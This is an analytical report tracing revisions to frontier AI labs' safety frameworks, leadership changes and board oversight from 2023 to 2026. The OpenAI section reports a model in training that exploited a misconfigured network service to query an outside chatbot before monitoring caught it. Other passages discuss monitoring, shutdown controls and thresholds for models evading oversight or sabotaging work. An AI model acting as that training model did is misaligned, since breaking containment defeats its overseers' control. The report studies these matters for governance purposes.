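OpenAI appears not to have published a new Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. Its September announcement about Astra linked to the April 2025 version, and its *Safety* page lists no replacement among the posts from October 7 to November 9. On August 18, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards for training and deployment together. Constantin described this as a rewrite. OpenAI's milder wording suggests additions, but the April 2025 rewrite made additions and also dropped several commitments.

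For now, the stricter practices exist mainly in announcements. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety in a structured way before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, as used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to turn the practices into rules.

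OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, covers a model from research through use by OpenAI's staff to public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, 日本時事新聞 reported. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions, and the board's committee oversees them. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and monitors everything they do in research. The document describes what happens before release in much more detail than the April 2025 framework.

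OpenAI did not change the text of the Preparedness Framework in 2026, so it did not weaken the framework by the definition used here. Its practices became stricter, especially for training. But when OpenAI amends the framework, the advisory group reviews the change and the board can reverse it. OpenAI could relax a rule it has announced only in a post without that review, and outsiders might never find out.

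OpenAI has disclosed one incident that tested the August rules. On September 20, a model in training exploited a badly configured network service and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work, according to 日本時事新聞. If the 30-minute limit applied to this alert, staff far exceeded it. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent layers of protection.

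It has since built a central system, called Control Room, that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This would help if the two-and-a-half-hour delay in September came from shutting the work down, but not much if people spent most of that time deciding whether to give the order.

On November 30, OpenAI also proposed that developers, including its rivals, agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI left open both the threshold and the evidence needed to pass. It argued that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, and said its own pause had hurt it competitively. OpenAI's clause on rivals already made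 some safeguards conditional on what competitors do, and the next version of the framework could do the same to the stricter training rules.

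## Did Anthropic's change of responsible scaling officer precede weaker commitments?

Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish was the company's Responsible Scaling Officer under version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Jared Kaplan, another cofounder and the chief science officer, took over in October 2024, and Anthropic announced the change along with version 2.0. McCandlish stayed on as chief technology officer, so Kaplan could still ask him about the reasons behind the policy.

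Kaplan has probably held the post ever since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the officer's duties without naming anyone, and Anthropic's (2026) dated notes on policy changes from October 2024 to May 2026 mention no new officer. In October 2024 the company was also hiring a Head of Responsible Scaling, but neither document mentions that job, and it is unclear whether anyone filled it. Holden Karnofsky joined full time three months later, with the RSP as his main focus. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he described himself as an adviser who reported to the officer, so he may have done some of the same work under another title.

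Anthropic weakened its commitments after appointing Kaplan, but some of the changes came on the day it announced his appointment, and the largest came 16 months later in a policy rewrite that Karnofsky led.

### Nine versions in three years

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels. It uses ASL-3 for models that might help people with modest expertise make chemical or biological weapons. Until 2026 its policy also referred to a stricter ASL-4, whose security standard corresponded to Security Level 4 on a scale from RAND, an American research organization. That level would protect a model from theft by state-level attackers.

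The table sorts the main changes by whether Anthropic committed to less or more in writing.

| Version and date | Weaker | Stronger |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 19, 2023 | First version | First version |
| 2.0, October 15, 2024 | Ability to spread autonomously no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically; less frequent assessments; fewer fixed testing rules; wider escape clause | New threshold for AI research; more internal criticism and outside advice |
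| 2.1, March 31, 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for models that could help state weapons programs |
| 2.2, May 14, 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | None |
| 3.0, February 24, 2026 | No pause commitment; Security Level 4 becomes an industry recommendation; higher threshold for AI research | Risk Reports; Frontier Safety Roadmap; new category for sabotage by models |
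| 3.1, April 2, 2026 | Doubling researchers' productivity does not by itself meet the AI research threshold | None |
| 3.2, April 29, 2026 | None | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers |
| 3.3, May 26, 2026 | Unclear: revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4, July 8, 2026 | Narrower AI research threshold; fewer staff guaranteed unredacted Risk Reports | Anthropic must disclose redactions |

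Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2.

Anthropic must have written much of version 2.0 while McCandlish was the officer, unless the handover took place well before the announcement. The company had reviewed its first year under the policy and found four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had changed a test of how well models work autonomously, but hadn't updated the policy to match. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. In one subject, staff hadn't designed the tests to provide the policy's safety margin, which covered a sixfold increase in computing power.

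Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It dealt with three of the four partly by changing the policy to lengthen the interval between assessments, clarify the wording and remove the fixed margin. Before its new officer could have had much influence, Anthropic was already loosening rules it had failed to follow, whether or not the changes improved the testing.

Two other changes in version 2.0 mattered more. Under version 1.0, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have triggered stronger safeguards. Anthropic decided that the abilities it originally had in mind didn't justify ASL-3, so reaching them would now lead to more testing and faster preparation instead. Anthropic also widened the conditions under which it could relax its own safeguards. As Williams and Freund noted, version 1.0 allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless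 developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 allowed it if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then invest heavily in making the case for regulation to the US government.

Version 2.1 came out less than three months after Karnofsky joined. In it, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. Its reason was that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. It also committed to reconsidering all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The policy's changelog mentions the dropped promise, but the shorter note on Anthropic's website does not.

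Six weeks later, Anthropic amended a footnote to narrow the threats its ASL-3 security standard covered. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than a theft. It also argued that few employees could steal a model.

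The argument is reasonable, but the timing suggests another reason. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time the same month. Karnofsky later wrote that some colleagues had believed the safeguards were meant to stop even technically skilled employees with authorized access from stealing a model, while others had believed the bar was lower. He thought the higher bar was unrealistic in the time the company had. If his account is right, Anthropic settled an internal disagreement about what the rule required by choosing the easier reading, just as it had to start meeting the rule.

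### Karnofsky's case for version 3.0

Karnofsky already knew what the policy was for, because in 2023 he had worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, to develop the idea of a responsible scaling policy and pitch it to companies. He began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted its own policy. By February 2026 he had been pressing for the rewrite for about a year, and he took "significant responsibility" for it.

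He credited the old RSP with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak for help with weapons than they would otherwise have been. This required cooperation from people across the company who had other priorities, including those who ran the production systems, handled customers' complaints about blocked requests and worked with partners offering Anthropic's models. A public rule gave them a shared goal, though he was unsure whether this goal deserved all the effort it got.

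Karnofsky was less happy with the effect on security. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which make a huge model slow to steal. He considered this a reasonable bet but worried that the company had neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

Karnofsky's main objection was that Anthropic might soon have to slow down drastically while rivals continued. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that, within two years, its models would have abilities that required protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something about as disruptive, such as severely restricting who could use the models. He also thought the prospect of such measures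 distorted Anthropic's judgment of whether a model had crossed a threshold.

On February 10, 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old policy's AI R&D-4 threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. A model would cross the threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to write an affirmative case explaining how it had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing its own goals.

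Version 3.0 removed the AI R&D-4 threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. Anthropic no longer commits to writing an affirmative case, although it recommends a similar argument for the whole industry. This is a weakening by the definition used here, and it came just as the old threshold was becoming hard to avoid. However, Anthropic had published a report on the danger of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it didn't think the rule required one, and version 3.0 requires regular Risk Reports.

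Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite in its announcement of version 3.0. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't establish that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. The other two reasons were a political climate hostile to regulation and future requirements that one company could hardly meet alone.

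Karnofsky ranked the reasons differently. He wrote that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery, and that for him the rewrite was mainly about fixing design flaws. The accounts are compatible, but they differ in what they imply about whether the pause commitment might return. If politics was the obstacle, Anthropic might restore the commitment under a government more willing to regulate. Karnofsky's objections to rigid promises would still apply then, although he said that political will strong enough to slow the whole industry might change the situation.

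Anthropic's evidence on security was also weaker than it first appears. It cited a RAND report's judgment that Security Level 5, designed to stop the most capable attackers, is "currently not possible", but the standard it moved to its industry recommendations was Level 4. Karnofsky's argument does cover Level 4, because he doubted that Anthropic could stop state-backed thieves on the expected timetable. But this is an insider's estimate of how long the work would take, and Anthropic hasn't published enough for outsiders to check it.

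### What Anthropic gave up, and what it added

Dropping the pause commitment was the biggest loss. People still disagree about how firm the commitment was, but Williams and Freund thought it had made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. An actual pause would also have been a convincing warning to governments. Williams and Freund doubted that a Risk Report in which Anthropic acknowledged unacceptable danger but defended the release would have the same effect.

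They were less worried than other critics because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the escape clause had made every commitment conditional. They saw three choices for the company. It could keep the commitment and fall behind its rivals when it had to pause, or keep it and use the escape clause, which would tempt the company to understate how much danger it was adding. They preferred the third choice, dropping the promise openly and adding other measures.

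Even so, Williams and Freund thought Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum level of staffing or spending for its safety goals, or board approval for the release of any model above a certain level of ability. Those promises would have imposed little burden and wouldn't have depended on competitors. They also worried that other companies, many of which had modeled their frameworks on the RSP, would copy the retreat without copying the new reports.

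Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. It also promised a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is better and costs no more to implement. For future safeguards, Anthropic would have started with strict requirements under the old policy and could have lowered them if rivals did less, whereas it now starts with modest requirements and must raise them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

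The goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap are not hard commitments, but Karnofsky's experience with jailbreaks suggests that such goals can still influence a company, as long as missing them would be embarrassing. Anthropic has met some of the goals, though they varied in difficulty. By April 2026 it had met one by launching a set of ambitious security research projects, and it replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects.

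A harder goal was for Anthropic to become as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal on October 6, almost three months early, with an automated system that it compared with bounties run between April and September. This is real progress on misuse. But it doesn't answer Williams and Freund's complaint that the company is "grading its own homework", because Anthropic both set the target and judged the result.

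### The thresholds after the rewrite

Anthropic revised the AI research threshold twice more within five months. In version 3.1, it specified that doubling AI progress meant doubling the rate at which models' abilities grow, not how much researchers get done. Researchers could produce twice as much while overall progress sped up far less, so the threshold was harder to reach than some readers had supposed. Anthropic narrowed the threshold again in version 3.4 and admitted that it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

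A section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) explains such changes since the previous report. Anthropic then gave METR, a nonprofit, a private version of the report and a large amount of unpublished data so that METR could check the part about automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models as of July 15 were low, but said those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

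METR saw the unpublished evidence and still couldn't rule out that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold. Version 3.0 should have reduced the pressure on staff to avoid declaring a crossing, because fewer burdensome duties now follow, but it has not made the judgment much easier. It has helped outsiders learn about the disagreement, because the new policy includes outside review and Anthropic ran this review while it still considered its models to be below the threshold.

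On November 30, nine months after Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The old commitment had covered training as well as release. In version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic had added a statement that it could pause whenever it thought fit, even if no rule required it to.

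Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Since version 3.0, Anthropic's own policy has relied much more on willingness. The November pause is evidence of some willingness, so the lost commitment looks less damaging than it did in February. A written rule would still help if the company's leaders or finances changed.

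### Researchers who left

Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, about two weeks before version 3.0 of the RSP came out. In a public letter, he wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises and that it was hard to let values govern actions, including at Anthropic. He did not mention the RSP. Karnofsky had been working toward the rewrite for about a year by then, so Sharma's departure can't have started it. Sharma might have left partly because he knew about the rewrite, but he didn't say so.

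Jacob Coxon's resignation in September came too late to affect version 3.0 or any of its updates so far. Coxon objected that neither Anthropic nor its competitors were developing AI responsibly, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Other key employees publicly endorsed the warning, Nolan wrote in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026).

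Hubinger's reply shows that at least some of the worried people were still at Anthropic, in senior positions, six months after the rewrite. This counts against the simple explanation that the policy weakened because the worried people left. The reply is less reassuring about how much influence those who stayed have.

### Officer, drafter or deadline?

The change of officer explains little about how the policy changed. Anthropic seems to have prepared version 2.0 under McCandlish, and there is no public record of him opposing that version or any later one. Kaplan apparently held the post throughout the following two years, when Anthropic both weakened and strengthened the policy. With only one handover, nobody can separate Kaplan's influence from everything else that changed at the company. If he was still the officer when Anthropic adopted version 3.0, he must at least have accepted it, since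 Karnofsky was an adviser and couldn't change the policy alone.

The explanation that a new drafter changed the policy fits version 3.0 much better. Karnofsky has said that after he arrived, he argued for a different kind of policy and led the work on it. OpenAI has published nothing comparable about its 2025 rewrite. But Karnofsky's account doesn't establish that Anthropic would have kept the pause commitment without him. Anthropic's leaders expected to face requirements they thought they couldn't meet, and another drafter would have had the same problem. They may also have given Karnofsky the job because they already agreed with him.

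His involvement is a poor explanation for the earlier changes. He had only recently begun advising Anthropic when version 2.0 came out, and he hasn't said he helped write it. That version already contained the wider escape clause, which made Anthropic's safeguards depend largely on what its rivals did.

Anthropic's policy changes line up with deadlines more often than with who was responsible scaling officer. Anthropic relaxed its testing rules after missing some of them, narrowed ASL-3 security in the month it first had to apply it, and removed the AI R&D-4 threshold two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule out that a model had crossed it. Karnofsky would say that people learn what is wrong with a rule by trying to follow it. That is surely true of the three-day testing delay, but the security and research changes would have come at the same times if Anthropic had simply found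 the rules too burdensome. Drafts and objections from before each deadline might show which explanation is right, but Anthropic has published only the finished policies and its reasons for them.

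## Do Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI show the same sequence?

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI followed three different sequences. Only xAI loosened its framework after losing safety staff, and it had already loosened it much more before the reported exits.

Google DeepMind makes the Gemini models. Meta used to release its Llama models for anyone to download and now also makes a closed model, Muse Spark. Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok and has belonged to his rocket company, SpaceX, since February 2026. Together, the three developers have published at least ten versions of their frameworks. The table lists each version with the safety leadership changes that became public after the previous version.

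| Version | Date | Main change in wording | Leadership changes since the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google 1.0 | May 17, 2024 | First version | Google had moved some responsible AI teams into DeepMind a month earlier |
| Google 2.0 | February 4, 2025 | Stronger: general release of a model with dangerous misuse abilities needs an approved safety case | None known |
| Google 3.0 | September 22, 2025 | Stronger: new manipulation threshold. Weaker: no fixed testing interval (possibly dropped in 2.0) | None known |
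| Google 3.1 | April 17, 2026 | Stronger: earlier thresholds and better security | None known |
| Meta, first framework | February 2025 | First version | Not applicable |
| Meta, second framework | April 8, 2026 | Stronger: adds loss of control | New AI division under Alexandr Wang |
| xAI draft | February 2025 | First version | Not applicable |
| xAI final | August 20, 2025 | Weaker: drops test thresholds. Stronger: covers current models | None known |
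| xAI, renamed | December 31, 2025 | Unclear | Unclear |
| xAI, updated | June 30, 2026 | Slightly weaker: one fewer outside standard | Exit of the cofounder who led safety; reported loss of the safety team |

### Google kept its leaders and still dropped commitments

Google has been unusually open about who worked on its framework. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced version 1.0 in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. For version 2.0, Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) named five drafters and nine leaders, including Anca Dragan, Helen King, Allan Dafoe and the lab's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced version 3.0 in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. Dafoe did not sign that post, but he may have kept working on the framework.

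King and Dragan were therefore involved from the first version to the third. During that time, Google dropped its fixed testing schedule. Under version 1.0, it planned to retest its models whenever training compute had grown sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning (Albergotti, 2024, *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*). By version 3.0, it had tied its risk assessments to releases instead.

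According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, Google fully assesses a new model before its first release outside the company. After further training, it checks whether the model has materially improved, using evidence such as the model's size and its scores on general tests. It repeats the full assessment only if the improvement could undermine its case that the risk is acceptable. This might catch a sudden jump in ability sooner than a three-month timetable would. But Google now decides when a test is due, and a model could be used internally for months before the full assessment that comes with release.

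Google also removed a threshold. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, listed seven thresholds in version 1.0. One of them covered a model that could acquire resources and use them to run extra copies of itself on rented hardware. Version 3.1 has no such threshold. Its nearest equivalent asks whether a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control. These are different abilities, since a model might be good at earning money and renting servers but bad at hiding what it was doing. (Anthropic also downgraded its self-copying threshold, perhaps for similar reasons.)

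Over the same period, Google added several commitments. Version 2.0 required a governance body to approve a safety case before general release of a model that had reached a misuse threshold. In version 3.0, Google extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that can greatly speed up AI research. It also added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework.

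Version 3.1 mostly strengthened Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. In the September 2025 version, the thresholds for misaligned models were only illustrative, and Google had set no criteria for accepting the risk. Version 3.1 sets such criteria and adds lower thresholds meant to catch significant risks before they become severe. It also raises the recommended security for models with dangerous misuse abilities, to guard against insiders and well-funded criminal groups.

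In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a GovAI researcher called the update a meaningful improvement but found its new governance section thin. The section omits who makes which decisions, who can block a release and what happens when internal teams disagree. Version 3.1 was also the first version without its own announcement. Google added a note to the September post instead, so nobody signed the new version separately.

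One clause in version 3.1 resembles OpenAI's provision on rivals. It lets Google accept a lower level of security than it recommends if its protections match or exceed those on other models with similar abilities. If the whole industry had poor security, Google could meet this condition with poor security. Unlike OpenAI, Google doesn't promise to acknowledge such an adjustment publicly. Google's list of changes for version 3.1 doesn't mention the clause, so the clause may predate that version.

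### Google's changes of August 2026

The largest changes in Google's safety leadership came after version 3.1. On August 5, Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late at the time, and Google had lost several senior researchers to rivals, so there were plenty of reasons unrelated to safety for a change in leadership.

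Later that month, news broke that Google would move its AI Responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the division responsible for lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported fears inside the company that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. The team tests whether Gemini will help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies the psychological effects of chatbots.

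King, who leads this team, said that its work would not change and that it would keep its staff numbers, computing resources and access to DeepMind, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, on the Russian technology site iXBT. Google said that bringing its safety and responsibility teams together would give them more influence over its models.

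Google had made nearly the opposite argument two years earlier. Its *Building for our AI future*, published a month before the first framework, explained that Google was moving responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". King's promise of continued access, if Google keeps it, would preserve much of that benefit.

Google set a discouraging precedent in 2022, when it put an earlier review team, Responsible Innovation, into global affairs. Some members feared that the team would end up protecting Google more than its customers, and Google later broke it up, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*.

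Unlike Aleksander Madry at OpenAI, who changed jobs, King has kept hers under a different boss. She knows the most about the history of Google's framework and is still in charge of testing models, so Google has probably lost little knowledge. She may now find it harder to delay a launch. But Google says only that an "appropriate governance function" approves releases, so an outsider can't tell whether her team ever had the power to delay one.

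Google appears not to have revised the framework since April. Google promises a review at least once a year, so the next should come by April 2027 and will be the first with Kavukcuoglu running the lab.

### Meta rebuilt its AI division and then its framework

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. A few months later, after the disappointing release of Llama 4, Mark Zuckerberg began rebuilding the company's AI organization. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which supplies training data, largely to hire Scale's head, Alexandr Wang, and the best people from Scale's Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab, according to *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin et al., 2026). Wang brought Meta's AI work together in Meta Superintelligence Labs. Fortune (2026) reported that the upheaval left staff feeling "whiplashed".

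Meta's original framework stayed in place through the new division's first months. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed it among twelve company policies in December 2025. Meta replaced it on April 8, 2026, with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) described as "significantly updated and more rigorous".

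At least one clause supports that description. The first framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* adds the risk of people losing control of an AI system. But Meta's praise for its rewrite is weak evidence that it dropped nothing else, because a company's account of its changes can omit some, as OpenAI's log did.

Meta launched Muse Spark, the new division's first model, on the same day as the framework. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reported that the model was closed, a departure from Meta's earlier strategy. Anyone who downloads an open model can train away its refusals, so often the only dependable protection is not to release it. With a closed model, Meta can filter requests and ban users, so it could reasonably release a more capable system than it would have released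 openly. The same clause requiring "adequate" safeguards would then allow more than before.

It is unclear who maintained the first framework, who wrote the second, and whether any of the same people did both. The recruits from Scale AI's safety lab might have strengthened Meta's testing, or Meta might have wanted them mainly to measure how good its models were. Safety jobs very likely changed hands in a reorganization this large, so the lack of well-known resignations like those at OpenAI isn't evidence that the team was stable.

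### xAI weakened its framework before the exits

In February 2025, xAI published a draft safety policy that applied only to future models "not currently in development" and promised an update within three months. TechCrunch's *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* reported that the May 10 deadline passed without comment on the company's official channels. The article also cited a study in which SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, judged xAI's risk management "very weak".

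The final xAI (2025) framework came out on August 20 and no longer excluded models already in use. But *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on AI Lab Watch's newsletter, found that the biggest change from the draft was the removal of thresholds for test results. xAI still referred to "quantitative thresholds" that it "may utilize", so the post was presumably objecting that no score on a test of dangerous abilities would now oblige the company to act.

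The post also questioned the company's claims about security. A week after the framework appeared, Musk said that an engineer had taken xAI's entire code repository. Outsiders can bribe or trick employees, so a company that is poorly protected against its own staff is also vulnerable to many other attackers. The failure was in xAI's security practices, and better wording in the framework would not have prevented it.

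xAI had no known change in safety leadership between the draft and the final version of its safety policy. The largest documented weakening of that policy therefore came before the departures that gave its safety work a bad reputation.

xAI issued a renamed framework on December 31, 2025, the day before California's law on advanced AI took effect. Its safety staff were leaving around that time, though the exact order of events is uncertain. By mid-February, Norman Mu had posted a farewell on X saying that he had led the safety team through its first official Risk Management Framework. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Jimmy Ba, a cofounder who led research and safety, announced his departure on February 10.

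These exits coincided with the merger into SpaceX. *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?* (Ha, 2026) reports that at least 11 engineers and two cofounders said they were leaving in the week after the announcement. Musk suggested that this was part of an effort to organize the company better. In *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, a former employee told The Verge, "Safety is a dead org at xAI." Another account in that article was that the company had let the safety team go and that little safety review remained. Musk had announced a new structure with four areas: the main Grok model, coding, image and video generation, and software meant to imitate whole companies. None of the four was safety, although xAI could still have had safety staff within them.

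Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety" and pointed out that Tesla and SpaceX have no large, independent safety department, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that publishes news. But a safety framework requires somebody to decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and that person needs to be able to rule against the engineers who built it, even though engineers often know a product's dangers best. SpaceX has an outside check of this kind, because it needs a federal license to launch a rocket.

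In March, Musk said xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026), which also reported the exit of another cofounder.

After all this, the one passage of the framework that can be compared hardly changed. In December, xAI (2025) listed three outside sources of good practice: a US government standard, an international standard, and the recommendations of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, on matters such as testing by simulated attack. The matching sentence in the June 2026 framework (xAI, 2026) lists only the first two. This is a weakening by the definition used here, because xAI says it evaluates the listed standards every year and builds them into its safeguards. The change is very small, and an editor could have made it without thinking about safety.

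If the former employees are right, xAI's practice changed far more than its written policy. A promise to test models means little if hardly anyone is left to test them, and comparing documents won't reveal that shortage. The merger is also hard to separate from the exits because they happened within days of each other. The June document was still xAI's own framework, so SpaceX had not replaced it.

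### Sorting the cases

Google and xAI each belong in more than one group, so it makes more sense to sort periods than companies.

| | Framework weakened | No known weakening |
|---|---|---|
| Safety leadership changed first | xAI, February to June 2026 | Meta, mid-2025 to April 2026; Google, since August 2026 |
| No known leadership change | Google, May 2024 to September 2025; xAI, February to August 2025 | Google, September 2025 to April 2026 |

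The table omits xAI's December 2025 revision because the direction of the change and the timing of the staff exits are both unclear. It lists Google's self-copying threshold in the first period on the assumption that the company removed it before version 3.1, whose list of changes doesn't mention it.

Two of the entries without a weakening are provisional. Google has had no new version since August, so a later weakening could not have appeared yet, and Meta may have reduced commitments that its announcement didn't mention. The xAI entry at top left depends on one missing reference. The evidence is firmest in the bottom left. Google abandoned its testing schedule under leaders who had launched it, and xAI dropped its thresholds before any reported exit from its safety team.

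Even those two entries depend on what the companies chose to disclose. "No known leadership change" is a weaker finding here than it would be at OpenAI, where journalists have followed the safety teams closely and departing staff often say publicly why they left. Someone at Google who had insisted on the three-month testing interval could have moved to another project in 2024 without anyone outside noticing, and that entry would then belong in the top row. Google listed five drafters for version 2.0, which gives outsiders some names to check, but it published no such list for version 3.1.

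## Did changes on boards and oversight committees alter who could enforce the policies?

Google doesn't name the body that approves its releases, so outsiders can't track its membership. OpenAI and Anthropic name the bodies that oversee their executives, whose membership changed a lot between 2023 and 2026. Most of the changes gave the overseers more formal power, even while the companies were weakening their frameworks. But there is no public case of any of these bodies refusing, delaying or rewriting a framework revision.

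The table shows what each body could do by late 2026, under the two frameworks and OpenAI's other public undertakings.

| Body | Changes to the framework | Releases | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can review them, but has no vote | Can delay or halt them | Can "require reports and information" |
| OpenAI's board | Can reverse them | Can reverse them | Periodic briefings |
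| Anthropic's board | Must approve them | Hears of decisions afterward; must approve some Risk Reports | Risk Reports; quarterly updates on alleged breaches of the policy |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Gives advice | Hears of decisions afterward; must approve some Risk Reports | Risk Reports; regular briefings; can request an outside review |

A board can also dismiss the chief executive, whatever the framework says. OpenAI's board tried this in 2023.

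### The board that dismissed Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit, and Microsoft, its biggest investor, offered to hire them. Sutskever said he regretted his part in the decision. Altman returned within five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined.

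OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework less than four weeks later, so these exits can't have weakened it. But they did affect how effective its oversight clause was, which allowed the board to reverse Altman's decision to release a model. The directors knew what had happened to the last board that overruled him. Employees might well accept the reversal of one release, which is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, but a director would still have to wonder who would back the board if Altman resisted.

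The evidence that Altman's dismissal was about safety is mixed. A law firm reviewed the dismissal for the new board, and in March 2024 OpenAI said the review had attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not worries about product safety. Altman rejoined the board at the same time. Toner later said that he had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Bret Taylor, the board's new chair, replied by pointing to the review. If Toner is right, the old board had plenty of formal power but too little information to use it well.

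### A committee without the chief executive

Altman was one of the directors on the Safety and Security Committee that OpenAI formed in May 2024. The committee could only make recommendations, and he would have been helping to review safety processes he was responsible for. In September OpenAI re-formed the committee without him. Fortune (2024) reported that it would now supervise safety evaluations and have the power to delay launches.

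The new chair was Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and had joined OpenAI's board the month before. His research includes automated ways of testing how robust AI models are, according to the university. The other members were D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone, and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer.

A news report from the time, *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*, pointed out that all four committee members also sat on OpenAI's full board, which made it hard to see how independent the committee was. The doubt is reasonable because the same directors approve the company's plans and then judge whether to delay a product central to those plans. But a panel of outsiders would have had no vote on the board, and under the framework only the board can reverse a decision.

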